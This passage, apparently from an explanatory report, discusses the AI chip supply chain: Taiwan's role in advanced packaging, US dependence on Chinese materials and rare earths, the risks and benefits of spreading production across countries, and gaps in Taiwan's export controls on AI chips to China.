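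After the dies and memory are made, they still have to be packaged together. In April 2026 The Straits Times reported that American-made chips still went to Taiwan for this step. In January TSMC was still applying for a permit for an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. Until such a plant opens, or another company can package the same chips in volume, losing Taiwan would leave most of Arizona's AI dies unfinished. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

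American factories also need Chinese materials. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. A war would put these supplies at risk at the same time as it made the Arizona factories indispensable.

Keeping the best factories at home protects Taiwan's importance to its allies. In late 2025 Taiwanese officials described a rule that would keep TSMC's foreign plants at least two generations behind its most advanced ones. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in the last quarter of 2025, while its Arizona plant was still making 4-nanometre chips. The newest chips would therefore be the hardest to replace if Taiwan's production were lost.

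### Safer supply, more hosts

Dispersing production makes a sudden loss less severe. A disaster in Taiwan would leave 10% of the supply if Taiwan makes 90% of it, and 30% if Taiwan makes 70%. The danger may be greatest while production is moving, if Chinese leaders see their chance to hurt American AI shrinking.

Dispersal also creates more places from which chips can leak. As with the three HBM makers, a buyer needs only one place where the controls fail, so each new host country makes it less likely that they hold everywhere.

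Making chips in Arizona adds little to this problem, because the US government already writes the main rules. Moving most production there, though, would leave other countries with less say over who gets chips. Building factories in more countries would spread that power, but each government would have to be willing to restrict its own companies and prosecute smugglers.

Taiwan's record suggests that such cooperation can come slowly. As of October 2026, it didn't treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Its economy minister said that new rules would criminalise them, partly because of commitments in a trade agreement with the United States, but he wouldn't say when the rules would take effect.
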